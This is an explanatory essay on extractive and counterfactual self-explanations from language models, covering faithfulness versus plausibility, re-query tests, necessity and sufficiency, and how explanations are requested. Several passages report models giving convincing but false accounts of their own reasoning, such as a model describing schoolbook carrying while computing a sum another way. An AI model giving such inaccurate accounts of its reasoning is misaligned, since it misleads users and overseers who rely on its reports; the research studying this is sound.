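# Extractive and counterfactual explanations from language models

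## Self-explanations, and why a convincing one may be false

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer the text it receives. People use these models for many tasks, including sorting documents, such as deciding whether a message is spam or whether a reviewer liked a film. If a user then asks the model why it gave its answer, it will usually produce a reason, which researchers call a self-explanation.

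Suppose a model labels this invented film review negative: "Another Harlan Voss film, handsome to look at but dull." If the user asks which part of the review mattered, the model might return "dull". This is an extractive explanation, a list of words or phrases copied from the input that the model says drove its answer. If the user instead asks for the smallest rewrite that would make the label positive, the model might return "Another Harlan Voss film, handsome to look at and gripping." This is a counterfactual explanation, an edited version of the input for which the model says its answer would be different.

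### One answer at a time

Both explanations concern one answer to one input, not how the model treats the word "dull" in general. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it. They also point out that a feature can matter across a whole dataset but not near a particular input, or the reverse.

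Explaining single answers can still reveal a lot about a model, including faults that its accuracy doesn't show. Ribeiro and colleagues looked at a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. The explanation for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

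That explanation came from LIME, a procedure outside the classifier. LIME makes many copies of the input with random words deleted, records the model's answer to each copy, and fits a short weighted list of words that reproduces those answers for copies close to the original. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which scores each feature of the input (here, each word) by the change in the model's expected output when that feature becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. Both are perturbation methods, which alter the input many times to find which words mattered, whereas a self-explanation is just more text from the model.

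The obvious reason to ask the model instead is that it takes less computation. Ribeiro and colleagues report that a LIME run with 5,000 altered copies took under three seconds for a small classifier on a laptop. With a large language model, the same run would take 5,000 calls to explain one answer. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) say that the computation required keeps such methods from scaling to models with hundreds of billions of parameters. A self-explanation needs at most one more request. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) needed none in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, because they had ChatGPT write the label of a film review and the importance of its words in the same response.

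Self-explanations also require less access to the model than gradient-based methods do. Gradients measure how the output shifts under tiny changes to the input, and computing them requires the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Huang and colleagues could not use these methods on ChatGPT because it is a closed model. A self-explanation needs only a chat window, and anyone can read the result. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that the natural-language format often creates a strong impression of transparency. This is part of the problem, because the explanation may still be false.

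### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the two terms that later work on the problem relies on. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the model's answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other.

Suppose Harlan Voss has made a run of bad films, and nearly every review of them in the training data was negative, so the model has learned to treat his name as a sign of a negative review. It labels the example negative because of "Harlan Voss", and would have given the same label if the reviewer had called the film gripping. When asked for the important word, it returns "dull". This looks right to a reader, because "dull" is why a person would call the review negative, but it is a false account of the model's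 answer. If the model had returned "Harlan Voss", the explanation would have been faithful, but the reader would probably have thought the model was malfunctioning.

Classifiers do learn from names in this way. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) shows a simple classifier of film reviews in which "spielberg" had a strong positive weight, alongside "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". The word "seagal", the surname of an actor known mostly for martial-arts films, had a weight of larger magnitude than "failure". Anyone can print out such a classifier's weights and see the problem. A large language model has no such list, so a user has to find another way to check whether the name affected its answer.

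Plausibility and faithfulness are both different from correctness. A model can predict the wrong label and still explain faithfully how it reached it, which is what someone debugging the model would want. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses information, which makes a strictly faithful one a "unicorn". They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. They worry most about explanations that are highly plausible but not very faithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and believes that the explanation describes how the model reached the prediction.

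### The argument of Agarwal and colleagues

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) apply this distinction to self-explanations in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*. They accept that language models write plausible self-explanations, but argue that the sources of this plausibility do nothing to ensure that the explanations are faithful.

Developers train language models on trillions of tokens (words and word fragments) of human writing, which pushes every output, including explanations, towards what a person would write. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate responses and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Raters reward explanations that seem coherent to them. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this effectively optimises for plausibility, and suggest that it could work against faithfulness. They also say that researchers do little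 to correct the imbalance, because most evaluations measure plausibility and the field has no agreed measure of faithfulness.

They illustrate the danger with an imagined medical model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation cites white blood cell count and serotonin levels, which a physician finds medically sensible, so the physician accepts the prediction without further scrutiny. But the model actually relied on the number of days since the last visit, or on the day of the week of the appointment. Without the explanation, the physician might well have caught a prediction that looked odd.

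This argument's modest claim, that fluency is no evidence of faithfulness, seems hard to dispute, because training would have produced fluent explanations either way. The bolder suggestion, that making explanations more plausible makes them less faithful, is a conjecture, and some later evidence points the other way. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility and measured faithfulness across models, but cautions that the sample is small. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) finds that self-explanations from 18 frontier models help an observer predict what those models will do, although 5–15% of the explanations are highly misleading. A convincing self-explanation can therefore be informative, but it is hard to tell the good ones from the bad ones because both read well.

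### What training rewards

Little in training seems to push the model in the example to write "Harlan Voss" instead of "dull". In the first stage, the model learns to predict human text, which includes many people's explanations of their reactions to films, none of which describe this model's computation. In the second stage, a rater sees the review, the label and the explanation but not the computation, and so has no grounds for marking "dull" down.

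Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, people cannot supply correct explanations for a model to learn from. Ordinary prediction and rating do not reward faithfulness, so anyone who wants to reward it has to build the signal artificially. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) does so by inserting text into an input, checking whether the answer changes, and rewarding the explanation for mentioning the insertion only if the answer changed.

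Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares an explanation from one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with part of the computation that produced the answer. The model added 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one estimating the sum roughly and the other working out the last digit exactly. When asked how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic. The example is one short sum, and the tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, but the result is what one would expect if explanations follow human text.

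A model may still be able to report on itself. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) notes that because the same weights produce the answer and the explanation, the explanation could in principle draw on whatever produced the answer, or simulate it. Researchers disagree about whether this happens. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) claims that frontier models have privileged access to their own behaviour, meaning access that an outside observer lacks. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) is more sceptical. It discusses a well-controlled experiment in which models reported, with moderate accuracy, how heavily they had weighted different attributes in their choices, but points out that the models might have been retrieving a stored fact about themselves instead of monitoring a decision. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed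 and cites Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

### Why agreement with people does not settle it

Researchers cannot test faithfulness by comparing the highlighted words with a human rationale, the words that annotators marked as the evidence for a label. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes this comparison as a common way to quantify plausibility.

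The annotator who marked "dull" never saw the model. Two models could both highlight "dull" even if one responds to that word and the other responds to the director's name. Both would get a perfect overlap score with the annotator, but only the first model's explanation would be true. The score would be informative about faithfulness only if one already knew that the model decides as people do, which is the thing in question. Madsen and colleagues allow that a model could imitate people so well, both in classifying and in explaining, that its self-explanations are faithful without any self-knowledge, but someone would have to establish that by other means.

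The problem is worse when the model's answer is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations to work for incorrect predictions as well as correct ones, but a human rationale explains why the correct label is correct. If the model labels a glowing review negative, the passages the annotator marked don't explain the model's choice.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found that when models named the key evidence before editing a text, their edits matched human rationales better but tended to be less faithful to the models' behaviour. An evaluator who measured only the overlap with human rationales would have concluded that the explanations had improved.

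### Asking the model again

Since we cannot see the model's computation or rely on human judgement, we can only check the explanation against what the model does. The basic test is the re-query, in which we give the same model an altered input in a new conversation that contains neither the original input nor the original answer.

Madsen and colleagues call this a self-consistency check and demonstrate it with a résumé. They asked Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 whether a candidate was a good fit for a senior software engineering position, and it answered no. They then requested an edit of five words or fewer that would change the answer to yes, and the model replaced a bachelor's degree in biology with one in computer science. In a second session, they submitted the edited résumé with the original question, and the model answered yes. The fresh session is essential because the earlier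 conversation contains a request for a résumé that would get a yes, which might itself lead the model to answer yes.

The Voss review shows how a convincing explanation can fail. The model said that replacing "dull" with "gripping" would make the label positive. But when a tester submits the edited review in a new conversation, with the director's name still in it, the model still labels it negative. A tester can check highlighted words in a similar way, by masking "dull" and seeing whether the model can still classify the review. Neither test requires access to the model's weights or an opinion about what a good reason would be.

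Re-querying a model once with an edited prompt, however, gives only weak evidence about the effect of the edited words. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs, and that removing a comma can sometimes change the output.

More fundamentally, the re-query tests the model's behaviour, not its internal computation. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The answer and the explanation could agree even if different processes inside the model produced them.

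A slight change to the Voss case shows how a passed test can mislead. Suppose the director's name counts mildly against a review, "dull" counts for nothing, and "gripping" counts strongly in favour. The name alone produced the negative label. Replacing "dull" with "gripping" outweighs the name, so the re-query returns "positive", as the model predicted. But a user who concludes that "dull" caused the original label is wrong.

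## What a highlighted phrase claims and what an edit claims

In the last version of the Voss case, the edit flipped the label even though "dull" had not produced the original label. A highlighted phrase seems to imply that its words produced the label, but "the model relied on this word" has several meanings and can be true in only some of them.

### Two definitions

A model gives the label f(x) to an input x, which is a sequence of words. An extractive explanation is a subset r of those words. Any subset qualifies, so "Another" and "film" are extractive explanations just as "dull" is. A highlighted phrase is true or false only when someone adds what role its words are supposed to have played in producing the label.

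Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, supplied such a condition. They called the extracted words a rationale, and required it to be short and to give, on its own, nearly the same prediction as the whole text, f(r) ≈ f(x). A 2022 survey, *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing*, credits them with introducing the task of extracting rationales. Their system predicted the ratings that beer reviewers gave for appearance, smell and palate. One network, the generator, picked words from the review, and another, the encoder, read only those words and predicted the rating. Training penalised errors in the rating, the number of words picked, and every switch between picked and unpicked words. The last penalty favoured whole phrases. For example, if the system gives a beer five stars for appearance, it should pick out "a very pleasant ruby red-amber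 color". For appearance, the better of two versions picked 14% of the text, and 96% of the picked words lay in sentences that annotators had marked as describing appearance.

The encoder in that system never receives the rest of the review. A language model that names an important phrase has already processed the whole input, so the phrase alone might not have led to the same label. Later definitions of a rationale vary in strictness. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) still requires a "short yet sufficient part of the input text". *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes a rationale more loosely, as the part of the text responsible for the prediction, though it also lists sufficiency among the criteria for a sensible rationale.

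The definition of a counterfactual explanation already contains its condition. It is an input x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x). Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and would have granted it at £45,000. The applicant can understand, contest or act on this without knowing anything about the inside of the model. To find x′, they keep the trained model fixed and minimise

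λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output they want. The first term penalises missing that output and the second penalises straying from the original input. They raise λ until the output is close enough to y′.

Wachter and colleagues took the idea of a smallest change from philosophy, where it is called the closest possible world. David Lewis opened his book *Counterfactuals* (1973) with the sentence "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactuals, this sentence is true on Lewis's analysis if kangaroos topple over in the worlds most similar to ours where they have no tails. Lewis works out what would follow from a given change, whereas a counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would bring about a desired outcome.

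The explanation then depends heavily on how one measures distance. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that features are rarely comparable, because their numerical scales do not correspond in any meaningful way. For example, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. One student had a grade-point average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. Using plain squared distance, the search proposed a grade-point average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grade-point averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even an impossible change counted as a small one. When they adjusted for the spread of each feature, the search proposed 3.5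 and 33.1 for the same student and network, which shifted the explanation from the grades to the exam.

There is no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts. Kalyvas and colleagues use both the number of edits and the similarity in meaning, and warn that the edits they collect are not necessarily the smallest among all possible texts. No one can search them all. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by building inputs from a few table entries, such as a person's age and education, so they can try every combination and find the nearest one that changes the answer.

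### Necessary, sufficient or contributing

The classifier in this example is invented. It gives each word a score, adds the scores, and labels a review negative if the total is below zero and positive otherwise. "Dull" and "tedious" score −2 each, "lovely" scores +1, "superb" +2 and "sublime" +5. All other words score zero. The review is "A dull, tedious film with lovely costumes."

| Version of the review | Total | Label |
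|---|---|---|
| Original | −3 | negative |
| Delete "dull" | −1 | negative |
| Delete "tedious" | −1 | negative |
| Delete both | +1 | positive |
| Keep only "dull" | −2 | negative |
| Replace "dull" with "superb" | +1 | positive |
| Replace "lovely" with "sublime" | +1 | positive |

The classifier relied on "dull" in two senses. The word was sufficient, because it would have produced the negative label alone, and it contributed, because it pushed the total towards "negative". But it was not necessary, because "tedious" would have kept the label negative without it. The same is true of "tedious", with the two words swapped. "Lovely" pushed the total the other way, so it was neither necessary nor sufficient for the negative label and did not contribute to it.

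Researchers measure graded versions of necessity and sufficiency with two scores. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability of the answer falls when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words remain. The smallest set of words that is enough to produce a label can differ in size from the smallest set whose deletion changes it. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) cites earlier work that calls these the smallest sufficient region and the smallest destroying region. In the toy review, the smallest sufficient region is a single word, either "dull" or "tedious", while the smallest destroying region is both words together. A model that highlights only "dull" has therefore identified a sufficient word but not a necessary one, since "tedious" alone would preserve the label.

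"Dull" still seems to be a cause of the label, even though "tedious" would have produced the same label without it. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, deal with such cases using a distinction from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. A but-for cause changes the outcome when it alone changes, while an actual cause need only change the outcome under some setting of the other features. If "tedious" is deleted first, deleting "dull" moves the total from −1 to +1 and changes the label, so under deletion "dull" is an actual cause but not a but-for cause. Mothilal and colleagues give a numerical example with three features, all equal to 1, and a model that outputs 1 when 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. All three features are actual causes of the output, but only x₁ is a but-for cause, because removing either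 of the others lowers the total only from 0.6 to 0.5, which still meets the threshold.

"Necessity" and "sufficiency" take on another meaning when researchers apply them across many inputs. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) describes a probabilistic version, in which the sufficiency of x for y is P(y|x) and its necessity is P(x|y). Suppose that a model labels 500 of 1,000 reviews negative, and that 20 reviews contain "dull", 19 of them among the negative ones. The sufficiency of "dull" is 95%, but its necessity is only about 4%, because most negative reviews use other words to complain. One could also measure necessity as the share of reviews without "dull" that are not labeled negative, which is 499 out of 980, or 51%. These two ways of stating necessity are equivalent in ordinary logic, but their probabilities can differ. Neither figure shows whether "dull" mattered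 in one particular review.

### Why this answer rather than that one

Lipton's *Making a Difference* starts from the observation that not every cause explains its effect. Oxygen and a spark both cause a fire, but normally only the spark explains it. Oxygen was also present on days without a fire, so it cannot explain why there was a fire today rather than none. The philosopher Khalifa shows that the explanation depends on the comparison. Jane, rather than John, may have done well in chemistry because she studied harder, but she may have done well in chemistry rather than in biology because her biology teacher is poor.

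A counterfactual explanation is contrastive in this way because it gives a difference between the input and a nearby input that would have received another answer. In a task with two labels, the other answer is obvious, but many tasks have more than two. Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, had models sort the titles of food recalls into six classes, including biological, chemical and foreign bodies. In an invented title about salmonella in frozen chicken, replacing "salmonella" with "glass" explains why the label was "biological" rather than "foreign bodies", and replacing it with "bleach" explains why it was not "chemical". Both edits satisfy the condition f(x′) ≠ f(x). Mayne and colleagues remove this ambiguity by including the alternative answer in their definition. An extractive explanation would be "salmonella"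 in either case, because it does not mention any alternative.

In the toy review, replacing "lovely" with "sublime" correctly shows that the label was "negative" rather than "positive" because no praise was strong enough to outweigh the two complaints. But "lovely" was not evidence for "negative", since deleting it lowers the total from −3 to −4, further from "positive". A user who treats every edited word as a reason for the original label would wrongly conclude that "lovely" counted towards "negative".

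Words that an edit leaves unchanged can also have affected the label. The edit to "lovely" leaves "dull" and "tedious" in place, although they produced the label. Wachter and colleagues warn that, in discrimination cases, a counterfactual that leaves someone's race unchanged does not show that race played no part in the decision, even though one that changes it shows that the decision depended on race. In their law-school experiment, the same biased network scored black and white students, but the explanations changed race only for black students, to white. A white student who saw only her own explanation would have had no sign that the network used race.

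### More than one smallest edit

Several one-word edits flip the toy review. For example, "superb" can replace either negative word, and "sublime" can replace "lovely". These three edits also tie if we measure the change in score instead of counting words, because each raises the total by 4, from −3 to +1. If a model returns one of these edits, the user can't see that it was chosen from several.

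Philosophers disagree about whether there is always a single closest world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker's version of the theory allows at most one, while Lewis's allows ties. A standard puzzle involves the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian or Verdi French? Lewis took such examples as evidence that the possibilities worth considering depend on the context and the speaker's purposes. Wachter and colleagues similarly recommend offering several different counterfactuals, because the closest one may involve something the person cannot change.

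The smallest edit also depends on which kinds of edit are allowed. If only deletions are allowed, flipping the toy review takes two word edits instead of one. Wachter and colleagues mention an earlier deletion-only method, which looked for words to remove from a web page so that a classifier would stop marking it as adult. The method could not easily be extended to adding words.

Deletion tests whether the label stays the same when a word is removed. Replacement combines the effect of removing a word with the effect of adding another. If a neutral word such as "long" replaces "dull", the total is −1 and the label stays negative, so the flip from replacing "dull" with "superb" was partly due to "superb". In the Voss case, the flip was due entirely to "gripping".

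A correct extractive explanation and a correct counterfactual can therefore have no words in common. The words "dull, tedious" produced the label, and changing "lovely" to "sublime" would have altered it. When studies find that a model's two explanations disagree, that alone does not show that either is false.

### Negation, missing information and scattered evidence

In real texts, the words often depend on one another. Randl and colleagues give an example in which Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, labelled a film review negative. The review says that the film hints at being a blast, then adds, "Alas, these are only hints." The model gave this last sentence as the most important phrase, and its counterfactual replaced that sentence with "And indeed, these are more than just hints." Both explanations pick out the same sentence, but neither mentions the first one, and without it a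 reader would not know what was being hinted at.

Negation shows this dependence more clearly. Suppose a model labels "The film is never dull" positive. Deleting "never" would presumably turn the label negative, so "never" is necessary for the positive label. But it is not sufficient, because on its own it expresses no opinion of the film. "Dull" on its own suggests a negative label. Only "never dull" works as an extract, which is a good reason to prefer phrases to single words, as Lei and colleagues did. The smallest counterfactual deletes only "never". This edit clearly shows what the label depended on, but a user who looked only at the edited word might not notice that "dull" was also part of the reason.

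Extractive explanations fail when the reason for a decision is missing information. If a model that screens job applications rejects a nurse because her application does not mention a licence, no subset of the words in the application contains that reason. If the model would also reject a blank application, the smallest sufficient subset is empty, and no phrase the model highlights is needed for the rejection. A counterfactual can add the line "Registered nurse since 2019", and if the decision changes, the nurse knows what information to send.

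When the evidence is scattered, both kinds of explanation become somewhat arbitrary. In the tasks that Randl and colleagues used, a recall title had one or two important words, whereas the evidence in a film review was spread over the whole text. Suppose a review contains ten mild complaints, each scoring −1, and the strongest available praise scores +2. Any one complaint is sufficient for the negative label and none is necessary, so a model could highlight any of them as sufficient and be correct. Flipping the label requires replacing four complaints with praise, which brings the total score to +2. Any four will do, so there are 210 equally small sets of complaints to replace.

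In other tasks, the evidence lies in a relation between parts of the text. In natural language inference, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. If the first sentence is "The man is asleep" and the second is "The man is running", the contradiction depends on both "asleep" and "running". Kalyvas and colleagues observe that models can often flip the label of a film review by swapping sentiment words, while inference tasks often require changing the people, actions or relations described.

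### Comparing the two kinds by experiment

Mothilal and colleagues argue that attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP, which score features by importance, mostly capture sufficiency, while counterfactual methods capture necessity. They measure necessity (α) as the share of contexts in which a feature's value is a cause of the output, and sufficiency (β) as the probability of that output when the feature stays fixed and the others vary. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* partly supports this argument by citing a result that each term in the Shapley value, the average SHAP is based on, measures how sufficient a feature is when added to a particular set of other features.

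The two measures can differ even for a very simple model. Mothilal and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when 0.45x₁ + 0.1x₂ is at least 0.5, with both features equal to 1. LIME and SHAP rate x₁ as much more important because its coefficient is larger. But the total is only 0.05 above the threshold, so lowering x₁ to 0.88 or x₂ to 0.49 would change the output, and a counterfactual might name either feature.

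They then tested the top-ranked features from LIME and SHAP on three public datasets about income and credit, with 200 test cases from each. They searched for counterfactuals using the method of Wachter and colleagues and DiCE, a newer method that looks for several varied counterfactuals at once. To measure necessity, they let the search change only one top-ranked feature and recorded how often this was enough to change the prediction. To measure sufficiency, they held that feature fixed and recorded how much this hindered the search.

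Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary, but by less than their rank might suggest. In the German credit data, which has 20 features, the top three all had necessity below 50%, and often below 30%. Sufficiency was close to zero in that dataset and in the income data. In the third dataset, one feature, a loan grade assigned by the lender, dominated the predictions, yet its sufficiency was below 20% when measured with DiCE.

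These figures make the attribution methods look worse than they are. Mothilal and colleagues report that changing the features outside the top three could change almost every prediction in the German credit data, but they let all 17 of those features change together and compared the result with changing a single top-ranked feature. The sufficiency test is similarly demanding. "Dull" would fail it in the toy review because the search could outweigh it by putting "superb" and "sublime" in the other positions. The necessity test, oddly, would give "lovely" some credit for the negative label, since replacing it with "sublime" changes the outcome. Because the measure is a proportion, the credit should be small. A replacement for "lovely" must score at least +4 to flip the label, while a replacement for "dull" needs only +1.

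Their hospital case study is harder to dismiss. They reproduced a neural network from a 2018 study that used 222 features to predict whether an emergency patient would be admitted. Changing the feature that LIME ranked third produced almost twice as many valid counterfactuals as changing the one it ranked first or second. In about a quarter of cases, the third-ranked feature was the severity level that the triage nurse had assigned. The methods also differed in which features they ranked as most important overall. DiCE ranked triage measurements highest, LIME ranked the patient's complaints highest, and SHAP ranked demographic details such as race and gender highest, so an auditor who used only LIME might have concluded that the model was fair.

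The difference between necessity and sufficiency cannot explain all of this disagreement. LIME and SHAP are both supposed to capture sufficiency, yet their importance scores for the hospital model were almost uncorrelated. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of attribution are sensitive to implementation details.

All of these models were classifiers of tabular data, built no later than 2021. LIME and SHAP each follow a fixed procedure, so one can work out what their scores mean. But when a user asks a language model which phrase was most important, it is unclear from the question and the answer whether "important" means necessary, sufficient or merely contributing.

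## How each explanation is requested from a model

Researchers can remove some of this ambiguity through the wording of the request. They also choose the form of the explanation and what else the conversation contains. These choices can change the explanation, and some can change the answer it is supposed to explain.

### One exchange of each kind

Randl and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B the review of a film that only hinted at being a blast. They asked for the review's sentiment and told the model to reply with only one of two labels. It replied "Negative". They then asked for the most important phrase "influencing your assessment", and the model returned the sentence about the hints.

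They requested the counterfactual in a separate conversation so that the phrase the model had named could not influence its edit. They asked for a version of the review that would flip the assessment while changing as few words as possible. The model returned the whole review with its last sentence rewritten.

The classification prompt also needs care because it limits what a tester can learn later. Madsen and colleagues planned to mask the words a model named and see whether it could still classify the text, so they warned the model that the text might contain redacted words. They also let it answer "neutral" or "unknown" as well as "positive" or "negative". Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, gave a similar warning but allowed only "positive" or "negative", so their models could not answer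 that too little evidence remained.

### Asking for the important words

Madsen and colleagues asked for a list, of any length, of the words without which "the sentiment can not be determined". A list that meets this definition may have to include words that counted against the label, although the wording seems to request only those that were necessary for it. In the invented review "A dull, tedious film with lovely costumes", masking "dull" and "tedious" leaves a favourable review, whose sentiment is easy to determine. The list must therefore also include "lovely", which counted against the negative label.

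Madsen and colleagues asked about the sentiment of the text, not the model's own answer. A model can pick out the emotional words in a text without reporting anything about itself. They also tried asking what "you" or "a human" would answer, but this made little difference to how accurately the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 classified texts.

Fixing the number of words makes explanations easier to compare, since a model that lists half the text will probably include something that matters. Doi and colleagues asked for the single word without which the sentiment could not be determined. The sentiment of the invented review stays clear whichever word is removed, so no word fits that description. The model has to return one anyway, and a reader couldn't tell from it that the question had no correct answer. Randl and colleagues asked for as many phrases as human annotators had marked, which was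 up to six in a film review. This makes the model's explanations easier to compare with the annotators' choices, but it gives the model part of the human answer, and the model may have relied on more or fewer phrases.

Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to list the most significant words in a review, about one for every five words of text, ranked from most to least positive. In a negative review, this order puts the best evidence for the label at the bottom.

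They also asked for a score between −1 and 1, to three decimal places, for every word and punctuation mark. They described the score as the word's importance, but also wrote that −1 implied negative sentiment and 1 positive sentiment. Importance and sentiment are different quantities, because a very negative word can be very important. ChatGPT seems to have switched between them. In a review that praised a film's "portrait of a conflicted soldier", it gave "conflicted" a score of −0.5 under one version of the prompt and 0.8 under another. It labelled another review negative but gave none of its words a score below zero.

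The scores were also much coarser than three decimal places would suggest. The average review had 18.2 words but only 2.72 different scores under one version of the prompt and 5.69 under the other, so Huang and colleagues had to break many ties at random. They struggled to get a consistent format until they requested a Python list, and then worried that such an unnatural format might make the scores less faithful. Randl and colleagues object that language models are not designed to produce numerical scores for each word. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) still used scores, but defined in the prompt what a score represented. The task was to decide whether two database records describe the same thing, such as the same camera.

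In a redaction, the model returns the input with the words it identifies as important masked. Madsen and colleagues suggest that this may be easier than listing the words, because language models probably have built-in mechanisms for copying text. A redaction also shows which occurrence of a repeated word the model selected, whereas Randl and colleagues, working from lists, had to assume it was the first. A model could mask the entire text, which would pass a test of whether the remaining text can still be classified but would be useless to a reader. Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen.

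### Outputs that break the instructions

Models often don't return what the researcher requested. If a review contains "dull" and the model lists "boring", software that masks the listed words will find nothing to mask. The model's answer will stay the same, and a careless tester will conclude that the model named an unimportant word.

Doi and colleagues discarded such outputs before testing. A list could contain only words from the input, and a redaction had to leave the rest of the text unchanged. A counterfactual could not contain the redaction marker or the name of a label. They also discarded any output that listed, masked or edited the wrong number of words. They tested two sizes of Tulu-2, a version of Llama 2, on 5,000 social media posts, asking for one word each time. The usable outputs were:

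| Model | Lists | Redactions | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-2 7B | 4,600 | 886 | 529 |
| Tulu-2 13B | 4,618 | 1,291 | 1,072 |

Doi and colleagues treat the discarded outputs as failures to follow instructions, not as unfaithful explanations. This seems right, since an edit that changes three words instead of one may still describe the model accurately. But discarding them leaves the smaller model's counterfactual score based on about a tenth of the posts, which may not be typical of the rest.

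More recent models can also fail at this stage. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) rejected outputs that were just a punctuation mark or were far shorter than the input. On a set of hypothetical decisions, such as whether to grant someone a loan, Gemma 2 9B produced a usable edit only 16% of the time, while the other six models did so at least 89% of the time.

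### Asking for an edit

A request for a counterfactual may or may not name the target label. Madsen and colleagues compared naming the sentiment they wanted with asking for the opposite of the current one. When there are more than two labels, a model given no target can choose whichever is easiest to reach. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues avoided this by naming one of the other labels, picked at random.

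They also specified target answers for arithmetic problems. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 16 to a problem about the weight of a box of sweets. When they asked the model to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed an initial weight of 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the new problem is 22, but the model answered 26. The edit succeeds if the answer only has to change, but fails if it has to become 25.

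Naming the target label can cause problems. Madsen and colleagues point out that if a model wrongly labels a positive review negative, and the researcher then requests a negative version, the model could return the review unchanged and appear to succeed. They kept only inputs the model had classified correctly, which leaves out the mistakes that someone debugging the model would most want to understand. Kalyvas and colleagues instead named the opposite of the label the model had given. When a label is named, the model can also take a shortcut by writing "positive" into the text, so Doi and colleagues banned label names from edits.

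Another choice is whether to ask for any edit that changes the answer or for the smallest one. Mayne and colleagues tried both, and found that models usually changed far too much when free to make any edit, but often too little to change the answer when asked for the smallest. For ordinary text, researchers tend to ask for "as few words" or "as few edits" as possible, which leaves it unclear whether replacing one word with a long phrase counts as a small change. Mayne and colleagues used tables of numbers, so they could measure the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's range and average the fractions. Their prompt explained how they would judge minimality and gave the permitted range of each feature, so a model that fails probably hasn't just misunderstood what "smallest" means.

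A definition can also steer the model towards particular words. In their prompt, Kalyvas and colleagues defined a counterfactual explanation as a minimal edit that changes the words or phrases "crucial for classification". This definition discourages replacing "lovely" with "sublime" in the invented review, even though that edit is as small as replacing "dull" with "superb". A counterfactual written to this definition is therefore more likely to agree with an extractive explanation.

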